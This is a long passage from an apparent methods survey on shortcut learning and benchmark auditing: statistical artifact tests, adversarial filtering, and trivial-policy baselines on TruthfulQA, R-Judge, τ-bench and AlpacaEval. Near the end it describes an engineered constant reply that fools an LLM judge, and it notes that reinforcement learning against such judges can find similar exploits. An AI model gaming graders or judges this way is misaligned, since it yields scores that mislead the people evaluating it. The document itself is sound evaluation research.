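A task without the shortcut is better for finding out whether and how well a method can teach the objective, because training doesn't reward the heuristic and the final score is fairly easy to interpret. But such tasks are hard to find, and a new one can bring its own heuristics, as the Reddit task did with requests for advice. Success on them is also weak evidence of how the method would do where a shortcut is available, as it often is in practice.

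Planting a shortcut is better for testing whether a method favors the shortcut or the intended rule when the training data fit both, and whether a remedy changes that. Yang and colleagues penalized tool calls that a language-model judge labeled unnecessary, which cut the agent's search rate on tagged grade-school problems from 40.1 to 0.2 percent. Without the shortcut, the agent would have searched so rarely that the penalty could have had almost no measurable effect.

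This approach needs a control group trained without the shortcut, like the models Mishra and colleagues trained on the same questions with shuffled options. Without it, a low test score might only mean the model can't do the math. The results don't measure how often models learn shortcuts in ordinary training, where few cues are as reliable as "the answer is always A".

The team with the news summarizer should choose its training and test articles based on what it wants to know. To find out whether its method can produce faithful summaries, it should train and test on articles whose main point comes late. If it wants to know whether the method stops models from learning to copy, it should train on ordinary news and test on the late-point articles. Even in the first case, it should test separately for copying, since this takes little effort and may catch copying that the main test misses.

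### What these tests can miss

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model has failed to learn the intended rule but not that it has learned it. A shortcut can also keep working on new data, as it did in one of the oversight experiments discussed later.

Some researchers are trying to find shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces one tool that searches for unintended behaviors and another that traces them to the training data. It found such behaviors in a range of frontier and open models. These tools help, but a search can also miss shortcuts.

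Failing the test doesn't prove that the model used the suspected shortcut, either, because altered inputs can disrupt a model in other ways. With the nouns deleted, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer on 65 percent of MultiNLI items, up from 38 percent. This bias toward one answer accounted for part of the apparent failure. By raw accuracy, the model kept only 22 percent of its performance above chance, but correcting for the bias raised the figure to 49 percent.

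The intended objective can also be unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89 percent of the time. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training distinguished the two goals.

Finally, the rule a model learns can depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using data that partly fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. With some mixtures of data, models that differed only in random seed clustered near 0 or near 100 percent on the test that separates the rules, so an experimenter who trained only one model could have reported either result.

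## Statistical theory of shortcuts and attempts to filter them out

Researchers have to suspect a particular shortcut before they can build a test like HANS. Statistical methods don't require this. Researchers describe what a dataset without simple shortcuts would look like, check every simple feature against that description, and sometimes delete the items that violate it.

### Testing one word at a time

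Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should reveal anything about the label. (Matt Gardner also led the work on contrast sets.) If a task has two labels, and xᵢ = 1 means that word i appears in the text, the condition is

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every word i

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It tends to go with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use the correlation, but they object to it in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses opinions. The condition therefore follows from the intended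 objective and is not a fact about English.

Real datasets violate the condition because the people who write them have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as a kind of rejection. A writer thinks of an item from a balanced pool, and if it combines word i with label 0, discards it with probability r and starts again. Half of the candidates containing the word have label 1, and the writer keeps all of them. The other half survive with probability 1 − r. The share with label 1 is therefore

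1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r = 0 and 65 percent when r = 0.46. Collecting more items from the same writers makes the tilt easier to detect and easier for a model to learn, but doesn't change the share.

To decide whether a tilt is real, they use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. Suppose a word appears 200 times in a dataset with two equally common labels, and 130 of those appearances have label 1. Then p̂ is 0.65, the denominator is √(0.25/200) = 0.0354, and z is 0.15/0.0354 = 4.24. An uninformative word would score that high about once in 90,000 times. This would be very strong evidence that the word is informative if the experimenter had chosen it in advance.

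But SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and testing all of them is likely to make some uninformative words look significant by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold for z to about 4.96. The word in the example has a z of only 4.24, and would have needed 136 appearances with label 1 instead of 130 to pass. But the correction is deliberately strict. Among 28,000 uninformative words, one would expect only about 0.3 to reach 4.24, so the word is still worth examining.

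A high z also doesn't mean that a shortcut adds much accuracy. A word that appears 20,000 times crosses the threshold when only 51.8 percent of its appearances have the same label. And in a dataset of 10,000 items, guessing label 1 for the word that has that label in 130 of its 200 appearances gains about 30 correct answers over chance, or 0.3 points of accuracy. Single words rarely matter much, but combining them does the damage, as when the word-counting classifier labeled 67 percent of SNLI correctly without seeing a premise.

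On SNLI, the test flags a very large number of words, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near" that earlier rankings by strength of association missed. To see whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single-word inputs. Words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with the lowest z. Such inputs are very unnatural, and the researchers warn that a model may treat the same words differently in context.

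The main theoretical dispute is whether all these correlations deserve the same treatment. Eisenstein, in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), separates two conditions. A feature can be uninformative, which is the condition above, or the correct label can be invariant to it, meaning that changing the feature wouldn't change the label. An informative feature is most troubling when the label is invariant to it. For example, an actor's name may help predict a film review's verdict, but swapping the name shouldn't change the verdict. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features people call spurious meet neither condition, because the correct label depends on them. The word "not" is a likely example. An experimenter can safely swap actors' names to remove a correlation with the label, but deleting every "not" would change what the sentences mean.

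### Measuring a shortcut in bits

The z-test looks at one feature at a time, so it can't show how much a model could get from all of them together. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure this with a quantity that depends on who is reading. If someone encrypts a text, it still contains the same information about its label in the classical sense, but an ordinary model can no longer use it. *Usable information* counts only what a given family of models, V, can extract:

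I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X is the input and Y is the label. H_V(Y) is the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) for the family's best model that sees no input. H_V(Y | X) is the same average for the family's best model that sees X. The difference between the two averages is in bits.

In practice this takes two training runs, one with the input and one with a blank in its place. Suppose the model trained on blanks gives the correct label of some item a probability of 1/3, and the model trained with the input gives it 2/3. The input doubles the probability, so the item's value is 1 bit. The usable information is the average of these values over the test items. An item's value can be negative if the input misleads the model.

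To measure a shortcut, the experimenter trains another model on part of the input. These are the results for BERT on SNLI, where three equally common labels hold log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in all:

| What BERT sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| The same words, shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
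| Only words the two share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |

The last column is a simple average of the three classes. By this measure, the hypothesis alone supplies 48 percent of what BERT can extract. Shuffling the words removes only 6 percent, so SNLI hardly tests whether a model can tell who did what to whom.

The premise alone provides no usable information, but it adds 1.19 − 0.57 = 0.62 bits once the model has the hypothesis. This *conditional* usable information is the part of the total that could reflect a comparison of the two sentences. Measuring each sentence separately and adding the results would miss it. In Feng and colleagues' doctored dataset, where a pair of code words determines the label, each code word provides 0 bits alone and the pair provides the full 1.58 bits.

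Ethayarajh and colleagues also applied the method to a dataset for detecting hate speech. The full posts gave BERT 0.724 bits of information about the label. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. Almost all of that (0.482 bits) was information that the post's general sentiment didn't already provide. A model could therefore do fairly well on this dataset just by checking for these words, and miss hateful posts that don't contain them.

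One advantage of bits over accuracy is that an uninformative input is worth zero however unequal the labels are. Bits are also more sensitive to overconfidence. When the researchers trained models on SNLI for too long, usable information fell sharply while accuracy barely moved. A low value can therefore mean poor training instead of an absence of shortcuts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same framework with language models, notes that training a large model is not guaranteed to find the best member of its family. The formula requires the best member, so a reading of 0 bits means only that this training run found nothing. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses the values of individual items for a different purpose, to cut down large training sets.

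### Adversarial filtering

Once a model can find the easy items, it is tempting to let it throw them out. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced this as *adversarial filtering*. Their benchmark shows the start of a video caption and four possible endings, one of them real. For each caption, a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings, and the algorithm then looked for the most convincing ones:

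1. Pick some wrong endings for each caption, and split the captions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones, using only style: length, common words, short phrases and how predictable the text is.
3. In the test part, find wrong endings that the classifier easily rejects, and replace them with ones that it finds more plausible.
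4. Split the captions again and repeat until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60 percent to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings. People answered 88 percent of the final questions correctly, while the best models at the time scored below 60 percent.

BERT reached 86.7 percent within months. At first it was unclear whether it had found a shortcut or was simply better at the task. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, then trained it on the endings alone, and it scored 74.8 percent. It still scored 60.4 percent when the words of each ending were also shuffled. BERT could detect stylistic clues that the original filters had missed.

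The team then filtered again with BERT as the classifier. With wrong endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent, because there weren't enough convincing endings to choose from. With endings from GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. The team then added longer passages from how-to articles and ran several rounds of human checking to produce HellaSwag, on which people scored 95.6 percent and BERT scored 47.3 percent.

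The second filter aged in the same way as the first, since Chandak and colleagues' choices-only classifier later scored 87 percent on HellaSwag.

SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers. AFLite, which its makers first used to build a benchmark called *WinoGrande* (2019), works on an existing dataset by deleting whole items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

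1. Train a model on a small sample of the data, then set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the most predictable items, provided their scores exceed a set threshold.
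5. Repeat until too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

They ran it on SNLI using RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, for the first step:

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

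The random subset shows that losing five-sixths of the data explains little of the drop. If chance is one third, the gap between the hypothesis-only model and human accuracy grows from 29 to 66 percent of the range between chance and human accuracy. That is a big improvement, though the model's 48.5 percent accuracy is probably still well above guessing, unless filtering left the labels very unequal. People also found the filtered items harder, which matters for the objections below.

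### Down-sampling, reweighting and adversarial writing

*Down-sampling* uses a list of telltale phrases instead of a classifier. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched SNLI's hypotheses for phrases that usually occur with one label. For example, 85.2 percent of hypotheses with "video games" are contradictions. They deleted every training item containing a phrase that occurred with one label more than 70 percent of the time, which left 44 percent of the data. They then trained InferSent, an older NLI model, on the remaining data and, for comparison, on a random subset of the same size. The accuracy gap between test items where the phrases point to the right label and items where they point to a wrong one was 40.9 points with the random subset and 24.9 with the filtered data.

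The gap between easy and hard items narrowed mostly because accuracy on the easy ones fell from 96.9 to 86.4 percent. Accuracy on the hard ones rose from 56.0 to 61.5 percent, but the same model trained on all the data had already scored 58.9. So the model relied less on the phrases but improved only slightly on the items that can't be solved with them. The results for lead bias in news summarization were similar.

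*Label balancing* can keep all the items and change how much each one counts. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) first estimated P(y | h), the probability of the correct label given only the hypothesis, then weighted each training item by 1 / P(y | h). An item whose correct label has an estimated probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.1, while one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. Small errors in tiny probabilities would produce very large weights, so they added a smoothing term.

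They measured the remaining shortcut by how well a hypothesis-only model ranked items of one label above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With light smoothing, this score fell from 0.85 to 0.53 on SNLI. A model that saw both sentences dropped from 87.0 to 78.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary test, but rose from 73.8 to 75.4 percent on items a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

Balancing a dataset by adding data is more expensive but discards nothing. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) did this for questions about images. For each question, crowd workers found a second, similar image with a different answer, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right.

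Edits to text can also balance a dataset, but only if they change the label at the right rate. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edited items lose their single-word tilts if the edits change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the median per-word rate of label change was 43 percent, and almost no word crossed the z threshold afterward. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the tilts looked as strong as before. A word that stays in a review while the label flips will be just as informative about the opposite label, so the two tilts should roughly cancel if the experimenter pools the edited reviews with the originals.

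In *adversarial data collection*, people write new items that a current model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did this in three rounds, using stronger models in the later rounds and having other people verify the labels. The items were hard for the models of the time. RoBERTa scored 58.5, 48.3 and 50.1 percent on the three rounds after Le Bras and colleagues trained it on SNLI and then on each round's own training data.

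It's less clear that such data teach a model the intended rule. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers either to write questions that would fool a model or to write questions with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on ordinary questions from new sources. Adversarial writers seem to have habits too, which a model can learn instead of the intended rule.

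### What a filter removes, and what it leaves

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering out the items that a model solves easily removes artifacts, but it also removes items that test skills the model has properly learned, so the remaining test may no longer cover the task.

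They also point out that such a test can reward a model for making different errors from the filtering model, rather than fewer. Suppose the filtering model fails 100 of 1,000 items, and those 100 become the test. A new model that fixes half of these errors and makes no others is right on 95 percent of the original items but scores 50 percent on the test. Another model that gets all 100 right but fails 150 of the 900 deleted items is right on only 85 percent of the original items but gets a perfect score on the test.

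How often this happens in practice is uncertain. On HellaSwag, BERT still came first among the models tested, although the filter had used BERT to select the wrong answer options. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) ran AFLite with 18 filtering models and found that stronger ones produced harder tests. It also looked at items that people had written to fool a model, but only two of the models in the study had been targeted this way, too few to establish whether such items unfairly penalize the models they target.

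There is better evidence that filters raise the proportion of bad items. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the items hardest for BERT in SNLI and in a grammar dataset were simply mislabeled, so a filter that keeps hard items will tend to keep mislabeled ones. This may partly explain why human accuracy was 10 points lower on filtered SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may also delete items that are easy for good reasons.

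Their best reply is that training on filtered data helped on tests that other people built. They trained on 182,000 items kept by a milder version of the filter, then tested on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap heuristics fail. Compared with training on all of SNLI, accuracy rose from 88 to 94 percent for the first heuristic, from 28 to 46 for the second and from 22 to 39 for the third, though the last figure varied a lot between runs. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full data on all three. These results would be hard to explain if the filter had mostly kept noise. On most of the other tests, results from the filtered and full training sets differed by at most a few points.

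Zellers and colleagues accept that filters stop working as models improve. They want benchmarks to "co-evolve" with models, with a new round of filtering whenever a model beats the old filter. That suits researchers who want to rank systems every year. A team running a single alignment experiment can apply the idea more modestly by filtering with the same kind of model that it is about to train, since a weaker filter may leave clues that the trained model can find. The team should also keep the unfiltered test to see which skills the filter removed.

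### Balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make a more general objection with a toy dataset of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the dataset passes the test for single words. But a model can memorize the four pairs, and it will then misclassify "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

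Balancing pairs of words too would leave nothing to learn from two-word reviews, because each review would have to appear equally often with both labels. The same holds for longer texts when balancing extends to larger combinations, because a whole text is a large combination of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove enough shortcuts and still leave something to learn.

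They also doubt that a balanced dataset is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions fail in some contexts, but a reader without them would understand very little, since texts leave so much unstated. Balancing the exceptions against the rule would keep a model from learning the rule. They would rather give models richer context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and rely less on training with large labeled datasets.

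The argument about combinations is correct, but it applies only to balancing every feature. An experimenter can balance only the features that are irrelevant to the intended objective. In the toy dataset, a model should learn how "not" and "good" combine, so the experimenter should leave that combination unbalanced. The experimenter has to decide in advance which features are irrelevant, and no statistic can be used to determine this.

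The worry about lost knowledge also applies more to training data than to test data. A model keeps its knowledge that gifts please people when the test is balanced, but it no longer gets credit for relying on that assumption alone. Gardner and colleagues themselves seem less sure about training, writing that data should meet their condition to evaluate systems and "(presumably) to train them". In a footnote, Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing is useful for removing some shortcuts and can improve generalization. They deny only that it can remove every shortcut.

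### What a clean result certifies

Suppose a team trains a hypothesis-only RoBERTa on 50,000 items with three equally common labels, and it scores 33.5 percent on 2,000 others. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the team can say that this kind of model, with this much data, gains at most 2 or 3 points over chance from the hypotheses. The result also covers weaker methods to some extent. Usable information can't decrease when a family of models grows to include more, so if the larger family can extract nothing, neither can any family inside it. (This again assumes that training found the best model.)

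A strong model that sees the whole input may succeed by doing the task properly or by using a shortcut, and the number of bits is the same either way. The team therefore has to withhold part of the input or use a weaker model. A shortcut that needs both the whole input and a powerful model will then go undetected, as the paired code words could. So statistics can show that a dataset has no shortcut of a stated class, for stated models and a stated amount of data, but not that it has no shortcuts at all.

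*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states the class of predictors explicitly. It uses three fixed predictors to check the labels used to evaluate language-model judges. One uses only the length of a response, another uses counts of digits, punctuation and capitals, and the third uses sequences of up to four characters. Keeping the set fixed makes results from different papers comparable. All three predictors are deliberately weak, so a label set that passes may still have subtler shortcuts.

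However, weak predictors can be enough to discredit a benchmark. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trained a simple classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length and punctuation rates, without using any of the words themselves. On benchmarks for telling human from machine-written text, it scored between 0.833 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The combined score shows that a shortcut exists, and scoring each feature separately shows where it is. Deciding whether a feature is illegitimate again takes judgment. People and machines may really punctuate differently, but a difference in how the two sets of files were processed is certainly an artifact.

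Other shortcuts lie outside the text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tries to predict which public comments on proposed regulations succeed. It first counted a comment as successful if any agency response matched to it said that the agency had made a change. Comments with more matched responses had more chances to be counted as successful, so the number of responses alone scored 0.695 at predicting the label. Switching to a majority vote among the responses lowered this to 0.589. The paper found the problem by checking how its label was constructed, and a test of every word in the comments could have missed it.

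## Audits of alignment benchmarks with trivial policies

An easy way to check a benchmark is to test a program that plainly lacks the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. One option is a *constant policy*, which ignores its input and always gives the same output. If it scores well, a similar score from a real model is weak evidence of the ability. Researchers have tested constant policies, or rules only slightly more complicated, on several benchmarks that alignment researchers use.

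### TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA, from 2021, has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. It was designed for models to answer in their own words, but many researchers use a multiple-choice version with one true answer and several false ones. Many of the answers are paraphrases of each other, written to cover the different ways a model might phrase a free response. In multiple choice, these paraphrases help give away the true answer.

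One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five of the six options describe a mishap, such as drowning or falling in love with yourself. The correct answer, that nothing happens, is the odd one out. A second clue is logical implication. If only one option can be right, it can't be one that implies another. "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so a test-taker can rule out the first without knowing the subject.

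Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja applied both clues to 256 of the questions (*Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout, 2025). Their decision tree lists the options that survive each clue and guesses from the shorter list. In theory, it gets 79.6 percent right without seeing the question, compared with 22.4 percent for random guessing and 80.8 percent for the best model at the time. The theoretical figure is probably slightly too high because Turner made a logical error in labeling some questions. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the clues, the tree got 66.6 percent.

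TruthfulQA responded with a binary version, which pairs a true answer with one false answer that states the misconception. The response also argued that earlier scores were probably sound. If the extra options had been helping models, capable models should have scored higher on the old version than on the new one, but nearly all scored lower.

This argument rules out heavy use of the clues but not moderate use. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 75 percent on the binary version and, if it guessed blindly, 61 percent on the old version. If it used the clues as well as the decision tree did, it would score 83 percent on the old version, higher than its binary score, and the makers would have noticed. But if the clues raised its success at guessing from 22 to 40 percent, it would score 70 percent on the old version, which is 9 points too high but still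 below its binary score.

The binary version of TruthfulQA also has clues in its answer choices. Chandak and colleagues trained their choices-only classifier on it and scored 83 percent. I wouldn't count all of that as a shortcut, because many of the answers are complete statements, and a model that recognizes a false statement without seeing the question is doing roughly what the benchmark is meant to test.

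Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, avoided this problem by using features that carry almost no meaning. Their classifier uses six measures of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. It correctly labeled 68.9 percent of the answers as true or false. Negation matters most, and removing the negation count lowered accuracy to 62.5 percent. The researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in a test about misconceptions. But a model that had only learned to deny things would also benefit.

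| What the audit used | Version of TruthfulQA | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out and implication clues | Original multiple choice, 256 questions | 22.4% | 66.6% (79.6% in theory) |
| A language model trained on the answers | Binary | 50% | 83% |
| Six surface features | Binary, 790 pairs | 50% | 68.9% |
| Six surface features, after cleaning | Binary, 476 pairs | 50% | 52.2% |

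The last row shows the result of Audit-Prune, a cleaning method. It tracks the classifier's AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.715 before cleaning.

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the pairs.
2. Score each pair by how much its two answers differ in the direction that the whole dataset leans. Features that the classifier relies on more count for more.
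3. Delete the highest-scoring pair, refit, and repeat until the AUROC is at most 0.53.
4. Put back any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUROC above 0.53 again.

AFLite, the older filter, left an AUROC of 0.603 after cutting the data to the same size. The comparison favors Audit-Prune because it targets the features that the test measures.

A fairer test used 131 new questions whose false answers had the surface features of true ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers, each built on a different language model, on the full and the cleaned pairs. Five did significantly better when trained on the cleaned pairs, and none did significantly worse. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 26.7 percent with the full pairs and 45.0 percent with the cleaned ones, which is still below chance, so it was still following the wrong cues. The cleaned set may also contain clues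 that the six features miss.

The same six features do even better on HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. They reach an AUROC of 0.973 on its question-answering part, mostly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every answer over 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for GPT-3.5. The problem also affects a later benchmark, HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval.

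### Always answering "unsafe"

In R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score a constant policy would get on this benchmark.

R-Judge's main metric is F1. Here precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

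F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a fraction p of the records is unsafe. A policy that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct exactly when the record is unsafe, so its precision is p. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the current release of R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the 571 records are unsafe, so a policy that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The constant policy's score rises with the share of unsafe records, and would reach 0.947 if they made up 90 percent of the benchmark.

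*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging recall with *specificity*, the share of benign records that the model labels benign. The table compares the constant policy with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The counts for o3-mini are approximate because they were calculated from its published rates.

| | Always "unsafe" | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records called unsafe | 301 | 167 |
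| Unsafe records called benign | 0 | 134 |
| Benign records called unsafe | 270 | 8 |
| Benign records called benign | 0 | 262 |
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 |

By F1, o3-mini is barely better than a constant policy that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it. F1 gives o3-mini no credit for the 262 benign records it classified correctly, beyond not counting them as false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, counts them in full. The constant policy has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Any other policy that ignores the record also gets 0.5, because if it answers "unsafe" at random with probability q, its recall is q and its specificity is 1 − q.

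One real model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved almost like the constant policy. It labeled 96 percent of the benign records unsafe, and its balanced accuracy was 0.52. Its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70, roughly the same as o3-mini's, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have rated the two models about equally.

Specificity alone would be no better, since a policy that always answers "benign" gets a perfect score.

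### Refusing everything and doing nothing

If a benchmark contains only harmful requests and counts refusals, a model that refuses everything scores 100 percent. Adding benign requests fixes this if the score averages the share of harmful requests refused with the share of benign requests answered. Always refusing and always complying then both score 50 percent.

The benign requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. If words like "kill" appear only in the harmful requests, a keyword filter will pass the test. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is therefore a useful benign request. The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench test for excessive refusal.

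An agent can fail at a harmful task without refusing it. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and Wang and colleagues point out that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. An agent that tries to commit fraud but can't operate the tools gets the same credit as one that declines. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs benign tasks that require the same tools. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which hide the difference between declining and failing.

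An agent that does nothing can also appear competent. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The database should then stay unchanged, as it would if the agent did nothing.

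Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses without looking up reservations or reading ticket rules. This agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent.

Many more capable models also scored below it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 percent, GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30 percent, and DeepSeek R1 passed 10 percent.

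Like a partial-input baseline, an audit with a trivial policy shows that a score can be gamed, but not that a given model gamed it. If both studies used the same tasks and scoring, doing nothing would pass 19 of the 50 tasks, while DeepSeek R1 passed only 5. R1 would then have failed at least 14 tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, so it clearly wasn't relying on inaction.

High scores need a second look. Up to 19 of Claude Opus 4.1's 27 passes could be on tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and readers can't tell how many from the overall score. Those tasks should stay in the benchmark, because refusing forbidden requests is part of the agent's job. But it would be better to report them separately and to require some sign that the agent checked the reservation and told the customer why it couldn't help.

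Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent benchmark can fail. It lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the ability in question, as on τ-bench. It lacks *outcome validity* if the grader marks failures as successes, as when a faulty software patch passes an incomplete set of tests. They built a checklist from this distinction and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any task.

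*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes having GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed runs on τ-bench's airline tasks to find errors in the benchmark. This is a good way to find agents that should have passed, but finding agents that passed when they shouldn't have requires reading the successful runs or running a do-nothing baseline. The baseline is still worth running on the successor, τ²-bench, because many of its tasks also call for a refusal, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026).

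### A constant reply that beats chatbots

Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 sends a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 compare each reply with one from a reference model. Because such judges tend to pick longer replies, the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which corrects for length much as the 2020 summarization study did.

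*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "models" that give the same reply to every instruction. Replies that simply praised themselves as accurate and complete won less than 1 percent of comparisons. Another constant reply was engineered to exploit the way the judge reads its prompt. A human grader would have given it no credit, but it had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified real model. It also matched or beat the best models on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench.

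Adjusting for one shortcut can raise the score of another, as the length control did here. The constant reply's win rate was 76.9 percent without the control and almost 10 points higher with it. The control offsets the judge's preference for long replies, so it raised the score of this short one.

An ordinary chatbot won't produce such a reply by accident. Zheng and colleagues found theirs by trying many variations and keeping those the judge scored higher. But reinforcement learning against a judge searches in the same way, so a judge that is good enough to rank existing models may not be good enough to train a new one.

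Much simpler replies still fooled later judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges answers containing only punctuation, and GPT-4o accepted up to 35 percent of them as correct. Judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none, so training can fix this particular weakness.

Testing judges has since become more routine. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audits 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for position bias, by showing them each pair of replies in both orders, and for length bias. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes choosing judges partly by null tests, which check how a judge behaves when there is nothing to prefer. I haven't found a test of Zheng and colleagues' reply on judges from 2026, so it's unclear how well it would do now.

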